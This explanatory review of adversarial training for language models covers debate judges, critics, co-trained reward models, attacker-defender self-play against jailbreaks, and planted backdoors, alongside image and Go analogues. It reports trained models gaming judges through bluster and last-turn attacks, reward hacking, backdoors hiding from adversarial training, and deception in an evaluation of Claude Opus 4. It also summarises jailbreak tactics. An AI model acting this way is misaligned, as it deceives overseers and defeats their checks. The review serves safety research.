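In a post about the debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. In every setup they tried, a solver trained on the judge's votes alone learned to fool the judge. The hypothesis is hard to refute, however. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy on a frozen judge and it became more accurate, but a supporter could reply that the run ended too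 soon. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that the judge has to learn, since in debate the judge stays fixed and only the arguments it reads change.

### When the opponent fools the judge

The opponent's reward comes entirely from the frozen judge's votes. Like any policy trained on a frozen judge, it therefore has an incentive to write whatever sways the judge, whether or not the criticism is true.

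In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer. The judge tended to favour longer text, and the opponent soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed, probably because a solver that loses whether its answer is right or wrong has nothing to learn from. Debate had stopped the solver from evading the judge, but the opponent had started to evade it. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

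The word limit kept the opponent from dominating, but the opponent still resorted to bluster. Although it was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, it conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. It wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. It was more aggressive with a 150-word limit than with a tighter one, but 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

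The reward also overrode a harmful instruction. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, but its accuracy recovered during training to about the usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest opponent is acceptable because a developer would use only the solver's first answer. They compare the opponent to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case, so that a solution has to be very convincing to survive. In their experiment, however, they use the same weights for both roles. The released model would therefore also have learned to bluff when asked to criticise, and its accuracy on mathematics problems wouldn't show whether that habit affects its other behaviour.

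An honest opponent might not have helped this judge much more. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the true answers to reward the opponent. The opponent learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

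### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with open-weight models. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both the solver and the opponent on the harder questions in MATH, a public set of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the solver could answer the first critique before the opponent had the last word.

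After about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The opponent had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy on new questions still kept rising, and it ended between the levels reached by training on the judge alone and by training on true answers.

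The solver could still improve under a bad judge, at least for a while, because its training, like GRPO, compares answers to the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones. Nearly every solution fails, but correct ones still earn more on average, so training makes them more probable. The solver loses this guidance only if the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often.

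Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration and make no claim about which method is better. They used a single random seed, put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the judge alone, and had no run with a frozen opponent. When they used a stronger judge, the methods no longer differed clearly in accuracy.

Wells and colleagues blame the hacking on the rules of their debate, which reward the opponent only for persuasion and give it the last word. But the main DeepMind version has the same two rules, so they can't fully explain why its judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues point to the task instead. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and assess most solutions to them, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable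 models, and updated all of the policy's weights.

The length of the critiques may also help explain the difference, although neither team tested this. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens, several times the longest DeepMind limit, and the DeepMind opponent also took over when it had no limit. Wells and colleagues suggest fixing their version by penalising the opponent if the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or by having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make debate robust or whether subtler tricks would keep appearing.

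### A critic whose claims someone can check

*RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), a 2025 paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, replaces the judge with a *validator*, an outside check of one specific claim. The critic's reward therefore depends on being right, and it gains nothing by bluffing. When the policy writes a biography, for example, the critic names the claim it considers most likely to be false, and the validator compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. Both models then update on the results.

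Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct if it meets every criterion, which is the same as saying that the lowest value of R over all the criteria is 1. Checking every criterion may be expensive, and for a program with unlimited possible inputs it is impossible. *RLAC* therefore has the critic search for the lowest value and trains the policy π_g and the critic π_c on

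max over π_g, min over π_c of E[ R(s, a, c) ]

This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with a language model replacing the search for damaging pixel changes. It has the same weakness, because a biography with a false claim gets the full reward if the critic misses that claim.

The researchers trained on 120 biographical subjects and tested on 50 others. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. Counts are averages per biography.

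| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Co-trained critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

For programming tasks, the critic proposes an input on which the policy's program should fail. The validator runs both that program and a reference program on it and compares the outputs. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 55.1% to 56.6%. Training on the dataset's own tests reached 55.9%, and training with a frozen reward model reached 55.3%. The differences are small, but *RLAC* ran about 192,000 tests in training, compared with 7.86 million for the method that used all the dataset's tests.

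The researchers also repeated the biography training on the smaller Qwen3-4B with a frozen critic. The share of true claims was 82.5%, slightly higher than the 81.7% with a co-trained critic, but the policy achieved this by writing less. It made 17.8 true claims per biography, compared with 19.6 for the untrained model and 21.6 for the policy with the co-trained critic.

By the end of training, about 19% of the claims that the frozen critic picked out were false, compared with about 40% for the co-trained critic. *RLAC* presents this as evidence that the policy had learned to evade the frozen critic. A shortage of errors doesn't seem to explain the frozen critic's lower rate, because about 18% of the claims on the test subjects were false under either policy. Picking claims at random would therefore find errors almost as often as the frozen critic did. This comparison is rough, because the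 critics' figures come from training, but it suggests that the frozen critic had become almost useless.

The programming results show the same pattern. The share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the policy was much less certain. On the HumanEval benchmark, the policy scored 93.3% with the co-trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

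Training the critic did not help without a working validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels, the share of true claims fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Random labels are an extreme case, so this result doesn't show how many mistakes a validator can make before training fails. The validator also has to stop the critic from winning by attributing a false claim to a biography that doesn't contain it, so the validator first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic identified.

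The biography results have the same weakness as Goodfire's hallucination experiment. The validator is part of FactScore, the tool that measured the final accuracy, so its errors could count as improvements. The programming benchmarks use separate tests and don't have this problem. The method also needs an easy and reliable way to check a single claim, so it can't be used for the tasks that debate is meant for, where no such check exists.

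### Reward models that update during training

A developer can also update the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called R2M that avoids the expense of collecting new human labels and retraining the whole reward model after every policy update. The reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input along with its text, and R2M updates a small part of the reward model's weights after each policy update, without new labels.

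For this adjustment, R2M takes the answers to a prompt that got the highest and lowest scores from the reward model itself. It treats the higher-scoring answer as the better one and trains mainly on the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the higher score, r_l is the lower score, and σ converts their difference into a probability. The loss gets smaller as the difference grows. A second term in the loss also spreads the scores further apart.

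This procedure can reinforce the reward model's mistakes, as can happen when a lie detector is trained on its own labels. If the reward model scores an invented fact above an honest admission of ignorance, the update widens the gap between their scores.

Huang and colleagues argue that the policy's activations add information about what people prefer. They found that in the deeper layers, answers with the same human preference label had more similar activations than answers with different labels. In their main test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered general user requests from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The table gives this win rate, corrected for length.

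| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Updated, without activations | 31.0% |
| Updated, with noise in place of activations | 25.4% |
| Updated, with activations (R2M) | 34.5% |

The activations clearly contributed to the gain, since replacing them with noise removed it. Updating the reward model without them was less reliable. In summarising forum posts, the win rate was 75.3% with a frozen reward model, 66.9% when the reward model was updated without the activations, and 81.6% with R2M.

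None of these figures measures whether the policy's answers are correct. A language model is the judge in both AlpacaEval 2 and the other conversation benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, and the summarisation result is also a preference rate. They did find that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. But those preferences came from GPT-4, and the answers came from a fixed dataset, so the test couldn't show whether the reward model had learned to recognise when the policy was exploiting it.

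Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M makes the reward model harder to exploit, because the policy moved further from its starting model with R2M and still won more comparisons. Evasion could also explain these results, since the policy that invented rules to justify its refusals also did very well in a judge's comparisons. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by training a policy with R2M on mathematics problems and using Kenton and colleagues' method of comparing the reward with an answer key.

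## Language models trained against attackers that also learn

An attacker writes first and the policy has to reply well, whereas a judge or a debating opponent responds to something the policy has already written. Between June 2025 and June 2026, three research groups published methods that train a language model (the defender) together with an attacker that learns from its failures.

### One round of the game

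Self-RedTeam, the method for which Liu and colleagues proved their equilibrium theorem, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plainly worded request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half of the requests are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half are similar but harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.

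The attacker first rewrites the request to make a harmful one look harmless or a harmless one look harmful. The defender replies to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Each side reasons in private before it writes. A frozen judge, WildGuard-7B, then decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

The defender gains or loses reward for the harmfulness of its reply, and again for refusing or answering correctly. If each part is worth one point, its rewards are:

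| Request | Reply | For harmlessness | For refusing or answering correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of these totals, plus a small bonus when the rewritten request stays in the same class as the original. This bonus keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced.

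The table shows why the game needs harmless requests. If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum of 2 each time. With an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, that defender averages 1, one that answers everything averages 0, and only one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2.

### Changing the players and the rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that giving the attacker and defender exactly opposite rewards makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal but exposes no safety failure. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, and it gets no reward for gibberish.

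AdvGame also uses separate models for the two sides, because Paulus and colleagues reason that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. Sharing one model can also weaken the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that their Llama attacker refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen attackers.

In each AdvGame round, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender replies twice to each. A judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two attacks. The defender trains on the loss

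−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

where x is the attack, y_w is the reply the judge preferred, y_l is the other reply, π is the defender, π_ref is its starting version and σ converts a number to a probability. This is DPO, the method from the lie-detector experiments, but with new pairs of replies throughout training. The judge only has to say which of two replies is better, so it never has to put a number on how safe a reply is.

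The third method, AdvGRPO, comes from a group at Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train the attacker alone first, then alternate, freezing one side for ten steps while the other learns. GPT-4.1 is the judge, and it scores the success of an attack as

A = a(c + d) / 200

where a is how closely the reply serves the harmful request, c is how harmful its content is and d is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A refusal has an a of about 0, so the attack scores about 0. A fully compliant reply with a harmfulness of 8 and a detail of 6 scores 0.7. The defender earns 1 − A on harmful requests and a separate score for helpfulness on harmless ones.

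### Results on fixed collections of attacks

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, among other models, and tested it on some of the same prompt collections. HarmBench contains attacks that other researchers had computed against other models. The WildJailbreak test set consists of requests disguised with tactics from real conversations. DAN prompts tell the model to adopt a persona without rules. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

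| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

The starting rates differ although the model is the same, because the groups used different judges and settings. The table therefore can't provide a precise ranking of the methods, but the rates fell too far for differences in grading alone to explain. None of the three defenders succeeded simply by refusing everything.

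These tests are evidence only of robustness to a fixed attack distribution. The WildJailbreak test data also resembles what Self-RedTeam and AdvGame saw in training, since both took the requests for their attack games from other parts of that dataset.

AdvGame worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but that of DAN attacks fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The model also answered 69.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute these refusals to a weaker attacker, which covered a narrower range of harmless requests that look like attacks. Three other defences, applied to a nearly identical model, let through at most 1% of DAN prompts, though all three refused more harmless requests than AdvGame did.

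### Whether the attacker has to learn

Training on any varied set of attacks might lower these rates, so the effect of the attacker's learning needs a separate test. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time after self-play and 56.6% after training the defender alone. On DAN, self-play had no advantage, and for all four models that had already had ordinary safety training, the attack success rate was 0.2 to 0.9 points higher after self-play than after training the defender alone.

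Both sides of that comparison were also trained on ordinary conversations, which preserves the quality of the model's answers. Without this training, self-play did clearly better on DAN for the Qwen models (5.8% against 12.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one). But that version became much worse at conversation, with its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 falling from 33.4% to 20.7%.

The comparison may also favour self-play for a reason unrelated to whether the attacker learns. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed dataset as static attacks, but the training requests they list are all plainly worded. If the defender that trained alone saw only those, it never trained on a disguised request, and even an attacker that disguised requests without learning would have given the self-play defender an advantage.

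Paulus and colleagues isolated the effect better by training one AdvGame defender against an attacker that learned only to format its output correctly, not to break the defender more often. This attacker still wrote new disguises for each request.

| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success rate | Original model | Attacker that doesn't learn to win | Attacker that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
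| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

On WildJailbreak, the share of attacks that got through fell by 53.0 points after training against the attacker that didn't improve and by 61.1 points after training against the one that did, so about 87% of the fall didn't require the attacker to improve. The other 8.1 points still matter because they halved the share of attacks that got through.

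In AdvGame, the choice of which model version wrote the training data mattered more than whether the attacker learned to win. Normally, a moving average of each model's recent versions writes the training prompts and replies, which smooths out sudden changes. When the latest version wrote them instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 49.5%, far higher than with the attacker that didn't learn to win.

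The attacker's strength also seems to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender against attackers of two sizes. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time after training with the 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2% with the 14-billion-parameter one. When they skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the average success rate over three runs rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 points) that the size of the effect is uncertain.

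They explain that an untrained attacker loses nearly every round because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. GRPO only compares attempts at the same request, so a defender that wins every attempt gets no training signal.

### Attackers that adapt to the finished defender

Two of the groups also used attacks that adapt to the finished model. In PAIR, a language model revises its attack after reading the target's reply. TAP is another automated jailbreak method that needs no access to the target's weights. GCG uses the target's gradients to find strings, usually nonsensical-looking ones, that make compliance more likely. Paulus and colleagues ran all three on the HarmBench requests, along with AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten attempts at each request.

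| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

The AdvGame defender's 11.3% in the last row supports the claim that it is robust to the attacker it trained with. The PAIR and TAP results are better evidence of hardening, because neither method was used in training and both could change their attacks when the first ones failed. The Self-RedTeam defender was not trained against AdvGame's attacker, so its smaller fall, from 55.6% to 40.9%, is also evidence of some hardening.

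GCG still succeeded on a quarter of the requests after AdvGame training. Paulus and colleagues had designed the defence for natural-language attacks, and the KL penalty kept their attacker close to readable text, so training never exposed the defender to nonsense strings. As with the image classifiers, the training covers only the attacks the training attacker can produce.

In their own tests of the same Qwen model, Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%. It barely helped against X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming succeeded on 44 of 50 requests (88%) before training and 40 (80%) afterwards. Each round of Self-RedTeam's training consists of a single prompt and a single reply.

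These attacks revise their prompts, but none involves training a new attacker against the finished defender, so they only partly support the claim that the defender is robust to a critic that can keep learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the AdvGRPO defender's robustness on fixed collections, which support only the weakest claim. They also trained a multi-turn attacker that succeeded on about 90% of requests to GPT-4.1, but the defenders in their results had trained against single-prompt attackers.

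### Attackers that settle on one trick

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to collapse onto a few patterns. If one disguise works slightly more often than the others, training makes the attacker use it more and the others less. Against a frozen defender, that disguise keeps working, so training doesn't push the attacker to find another.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assign each of about 250 attacks per method to one of 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story or setting. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks.

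They also calculated the effective number of tactics as 2^H, where H is the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and p_i is the share of attacks that use tactic i. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, H would be 2 and the effective number would be 4. The result was 1.9 for the attacker with a frozen defender and 4.6 in self-play. This is what the theory of the game would suggest, since the defender learns to resist a popular disguise and the attacker then has to change. But the self-play attacker still relied on three of the 35 tactics for 82% of its attacks.

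The results with AdvGRPO were less encouraging. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that GRPO tends to reduce the variety of attacks in co-training too, but their measurements come from attackers that trained alone. Those attackers nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or a crime novel. When rewarded for less predictable wording, they added settings such as documentaries and training courses, but the basic disguise stayed the same, and attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second technique for preserving randomness changed almost nothing.

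The two studies differ in many ways, so the contradiction is hard to resolve. One possible explanation is that AdvGRPO's attacker had trained against a frozen model before co-training began, and may already have been using mostly one disguise. Its reward also favoured attacks that followed a prescribed strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, or giving the attacker several strategies to follow, but haven't tested either.

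A narrow attacker is easy for the defender to evade, since refusing suspicious requests for novels would stop most of the attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be why their defender still failed on 24% of the DAN prompts. They stopped training once the attacker's success levelled off, because they expected further training to overfit the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

### The judge inside the game

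In all three methods, a language model judges who won each round, so its errors can affect what both players learn. If the judge mistakes harmless replies about a sensitive subject for harmful ones, the attacker is rewarded for steering towards that subject, and the defender learns to refuse to discuss it.

A judge's error in the defender's favour may be harder to notice. If the defender gives harmful instructions in a form that the judge passes, the defender wins the round. The attack worked but is scored as a loss, so training makes the attacker less likely to repeat it, and the attacker stops testing the defender where it is weak. In debate, by contrast, the opponent can at least point out the harmful passage.

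AdvGRPO gives the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because otherwise the defender could evade the judge by changing language. Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to stop attackers from earning reward by answering the harmful request themselves instead of writing an attack.

Paulus and colleagues found signs of a similar problem when they replaced AdvGame's comparisons with a judge that scored each reply separately. The rewards looked better during training, but attack success against the finished defender rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. GPT-4o, a held-out critic that had no part in the training, graded these tests. They interpret the result as reward hacking, though they caution that the two reward curves came from different judges. Noisy scores could also have produced a worse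 defender without any exploitation of the judge.

Liu and colleagues offer reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains don't depend on errors by its training judge. They trained one defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and graded it with WildGuard. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard. The WildGuard-trained defender should have done better if it had mainly learned WildGuard's quirks. They also note that attack success rates fell on the adaptive attacks, which other models graded.

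Their remaining argument is that several benchmarks, including DAN, have predefined labels and don't rely on a judge. This argument is weaker than it seems because, although a label can establish that a request is harmful, the reply still has to be judged. They describe using a harmfulness or refusal classifier to do that.

The AdvGame study provides a more independent check, because Paulus and colleagues graded the published 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model with GPT-4o. They confirmed that the attack success rate fell on HarmBench, from 31.6% to 16.8%, and on WildJailbreak, from 69.6% to 41.1%. On DAN, however, the rate was 36.3% both before and after training, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%.

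WildGuard's errors, the grading instructions, or a difference between the versions tested might explain the difference in results. Having people read a sample of the DAN replies would help settle it.

### A hidden behaviour that survived adversarial training

Training can correct only the failures that the attacker provokes, however good the judge is. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They then tried to remove it with standard safety methods, including adversarial training.

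*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the harmful behaviour survived. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and they looked safe in evaluations because the triggers were absent.

Suppose a model misbehaves on all prompts that contain a secret phrase and on 20% of prompts that merely resemble it. An attacker without access to the phrase finds some of the similar prompts, and training penalises the model for its replies to them. The model can avoid the penalty by losing the behaviour entirely or by limiting it to the exact phrase. In both cases the attacker's success rate falls from 20% to zero. No training example contains the phrase itself, so nothing in the training favours losing the behaviour over limiting it.

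Limiting the behaviour to the exact secret phrase is evasion, because the model still fails on that phrase. This doesn't contradict the Self-RedTeam theorem, which assumes the attacker can send any prompt, whereas a real attacker may never find the phrase.

The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor, but because the researchers planted the backdoor, it doesn't show whether or how often ordinary training creates one. Harmful behaviour that developed by accident might have a vaguer trigger, which an attacker could find more easily.

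Planting the behaviour makes the result easier to measure, though, because the researchers knew the trigger and could check directly whether the behaviour was gone. With an accidental habit, nobody would know which prompt to try, so the two outcomes in the example would look the same.

There is much less evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* draws a parallel with tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In those tests, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the model sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when questioned. But persistence within a conversation doesn't show that a behaviour would survive training meant to remove it.

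A learning attacker might find a backdoor trigger that a fixed set of attacks would miss. As long as the model also reacts to similar phrases, the attacker can learn from partial successes, and reinforcement learning can move it towards the exact phrase. But if the defender trains at the same time, it may stop reacting to the similar phrases first, leaving the attacker with no partial successes to learn from. Researchers could test which happens by planting a backdoor in a defender before co-training and checking at intervals whether the trigger still works.

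## Tests with a new attacker trained after the hardening

Paulus and colleagues tested their finished defender with adaptive attacks that revised their prompts, but they did not train a new attacker. In the stricter test, a developer freezes the hardened system, trains a new attacker against it with a stated budget of computing time or attempts, and compares the result with the same attack on the starting system.

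Training a new attacker against the hardened system is the most direct test of hardening, since attackers keep learning after a system's release. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, describes how a developer can train a detector of malicious text on the benchmark's attacks, but the attacker can then search again for whatever the new detector misses. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the published language-model defences they examined failed once attackers adapted to them.

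The most detailed evidence comes from other kinds of systems. With image classifiers, the attacker is usually a search procedure that can read the network's weights, not a learned model. The equivalent of training a new attacker is therefore running a new, stronger search against the finished network.

### Networks that disabled a weak attack

The attack on an image classifier that needs the least compute takes one step. For each pixel, it computes whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the network's loss, then moves the pixel by the full allowed amount ε in that direction. This works if the loss keeps rising over the whole distance. A multi-step attack moves a little, recalculates the direction and moves again.

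*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows that a network trained against a one-step attack can bring its training loss close to zero in two ways. It can harden by learning to classify every allowed version of a picture correctly. It can also make its loss curve so sharply around each picture that the attack calculates a useless direction, even though changes in other directions would still fool the network.

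Suppose a picture has a single pixel with a value of 0.50, which the attacker may change by up to 0.03. The network classifies the picture correctly at 0.53 and wrongly at 0.47. If the loss rises slightly just above 0.50 and then falls again, the one-step attack moves the pixel up to 0.53 and fails, even though moving it down to 0.47 would have succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in a large network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to resist one-step attacks. The table gives the share of photographs the network classified correctly.

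| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained against a one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One step, as in training | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| A small random step, then one calculated step | 20.0% | 35.2% |

The network classified pictures altered by the attack it had trained on almost as accurately as unchanged pictures. Adding a second step to the attack, or a random step to get past the bump, removed much of its advantage over the ordinary network. It was still more accurate than the ordinary network under both attacks, so it had partly hardened.

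Attacks calculated on other networks fooled the trained network about 36% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the same kind of attack calculated on the network itself. An attacker without access to the network's weights therefore did better than one who could read them, because the directions calculated from the weights were misleading. Attacks calculated on the trained network also fooled an undefended network less often, 31.1% of the time compared with 39.2% for attacks calculated on the ordinary network. Training had weakened the attack itself, which Tramèr and colleagues compare to reward hacking.

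Their remedy was to add training attacks calculated on other, frozen networks, so that the network in training couldn't distort them. This hardened the network only against attackers who couldn't read its weights. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from three held-out networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but error rates under the stronger attacks calculated on the network itself stayed about the same.

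### When training against an attack hardens the network

A weak training attack doesn't always lead to evasion. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tested them with an attack that took 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points. (This is a different Wong from the first author of the work on monitor evasion.)

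| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One slightly longer step from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of twice the allowed change, from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Changing only the starting point raised accuracy under the strong attack from zero to 44%. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because the training examples were more varied. A single step from the original picture changes each pixel by exactly −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. When they attacked the failed networks, the damaging changes tended to lie between those values.

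Tramèr and colleagues had also tried training with a random step, on handwritten digits. Their network classified over 90% of pictures correctly under the training attack but only 18.0% under a 20-step attack. Their random step moved every pixel by a fixed amount, so the attack could still change a pixel by only a few possible amounts. When Wong and colleagues repeated this version ten times, accuracy averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

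The failure can happen suddenly. Wong and colleagues saw reasonably robust networks drop to zero accuracy under a multi-step attack within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). They call this collapse *catastrophic overfitting*. In one run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around the thirteenth epoch, just as accuracy under the one-step training attack jumped. A developer who tracked only the training attack would have seen an improvement. *SORA* (2026) still uses resistance to this collapse to compare training methods.

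A held-out attack that takes little compute is enough to catch this failure. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one small batch of pictures after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under that attack fell. This raised the first network in the table from zero to 38.9% final accuracy under attack, although its accuracy on unchanged pictures fell to 71.1%.

The best evidence of real hardening comes from networks trained against stronger attacks. The digit-reading network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a multi-step attack classified more than 89% of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and they published their code and invited others to attack the network. Three years later, Wong and colleagues wrote that this kind of training remained effective, although stronger attacks had defeated many other defences. Digits may be unusually easy, though.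 Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. The results on colour photographs are therefore more informative, and even the most robust network in the table failed on about half of those.

For small digit-reading networks, Wong and colleagues could calculate the worst case exactly instead of searching for it. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of pictures had no allowed change that could cause an error after one-step training with random starts, compared with 96.7% after multi-step training. Unlike a failed attack, such a proof covers every attacker limited to those changes, however large its budget. But the calculation was already too slow for the same networks at ε = 0.3, so it is far from feasible for a language model.

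### Go programs that kept losing to new attackers

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker plays badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo doesn't recognize when a large ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger, so researchers call this a cyclic attack. The attack works even though a robust system should be easier to build in Go, where the rules limit what an attacker can do, the best programs play far better than any human, and the final score settles who won, so there is no judge to fool.

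*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. KataGo's developer had already built the first by adding positions from the cyclic attack to a small share of the program's training games. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and KataGo for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

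All three defences worked against old attackers. The original attacker never beat the program that had trained on the added positions and won 2.5% of its games against the transformer. The program trained over nine rounds lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained new attackers, which could query the frozen program's network but couldn't read its weights. The table shows how much the program searched before each move, because it plays better with more search.

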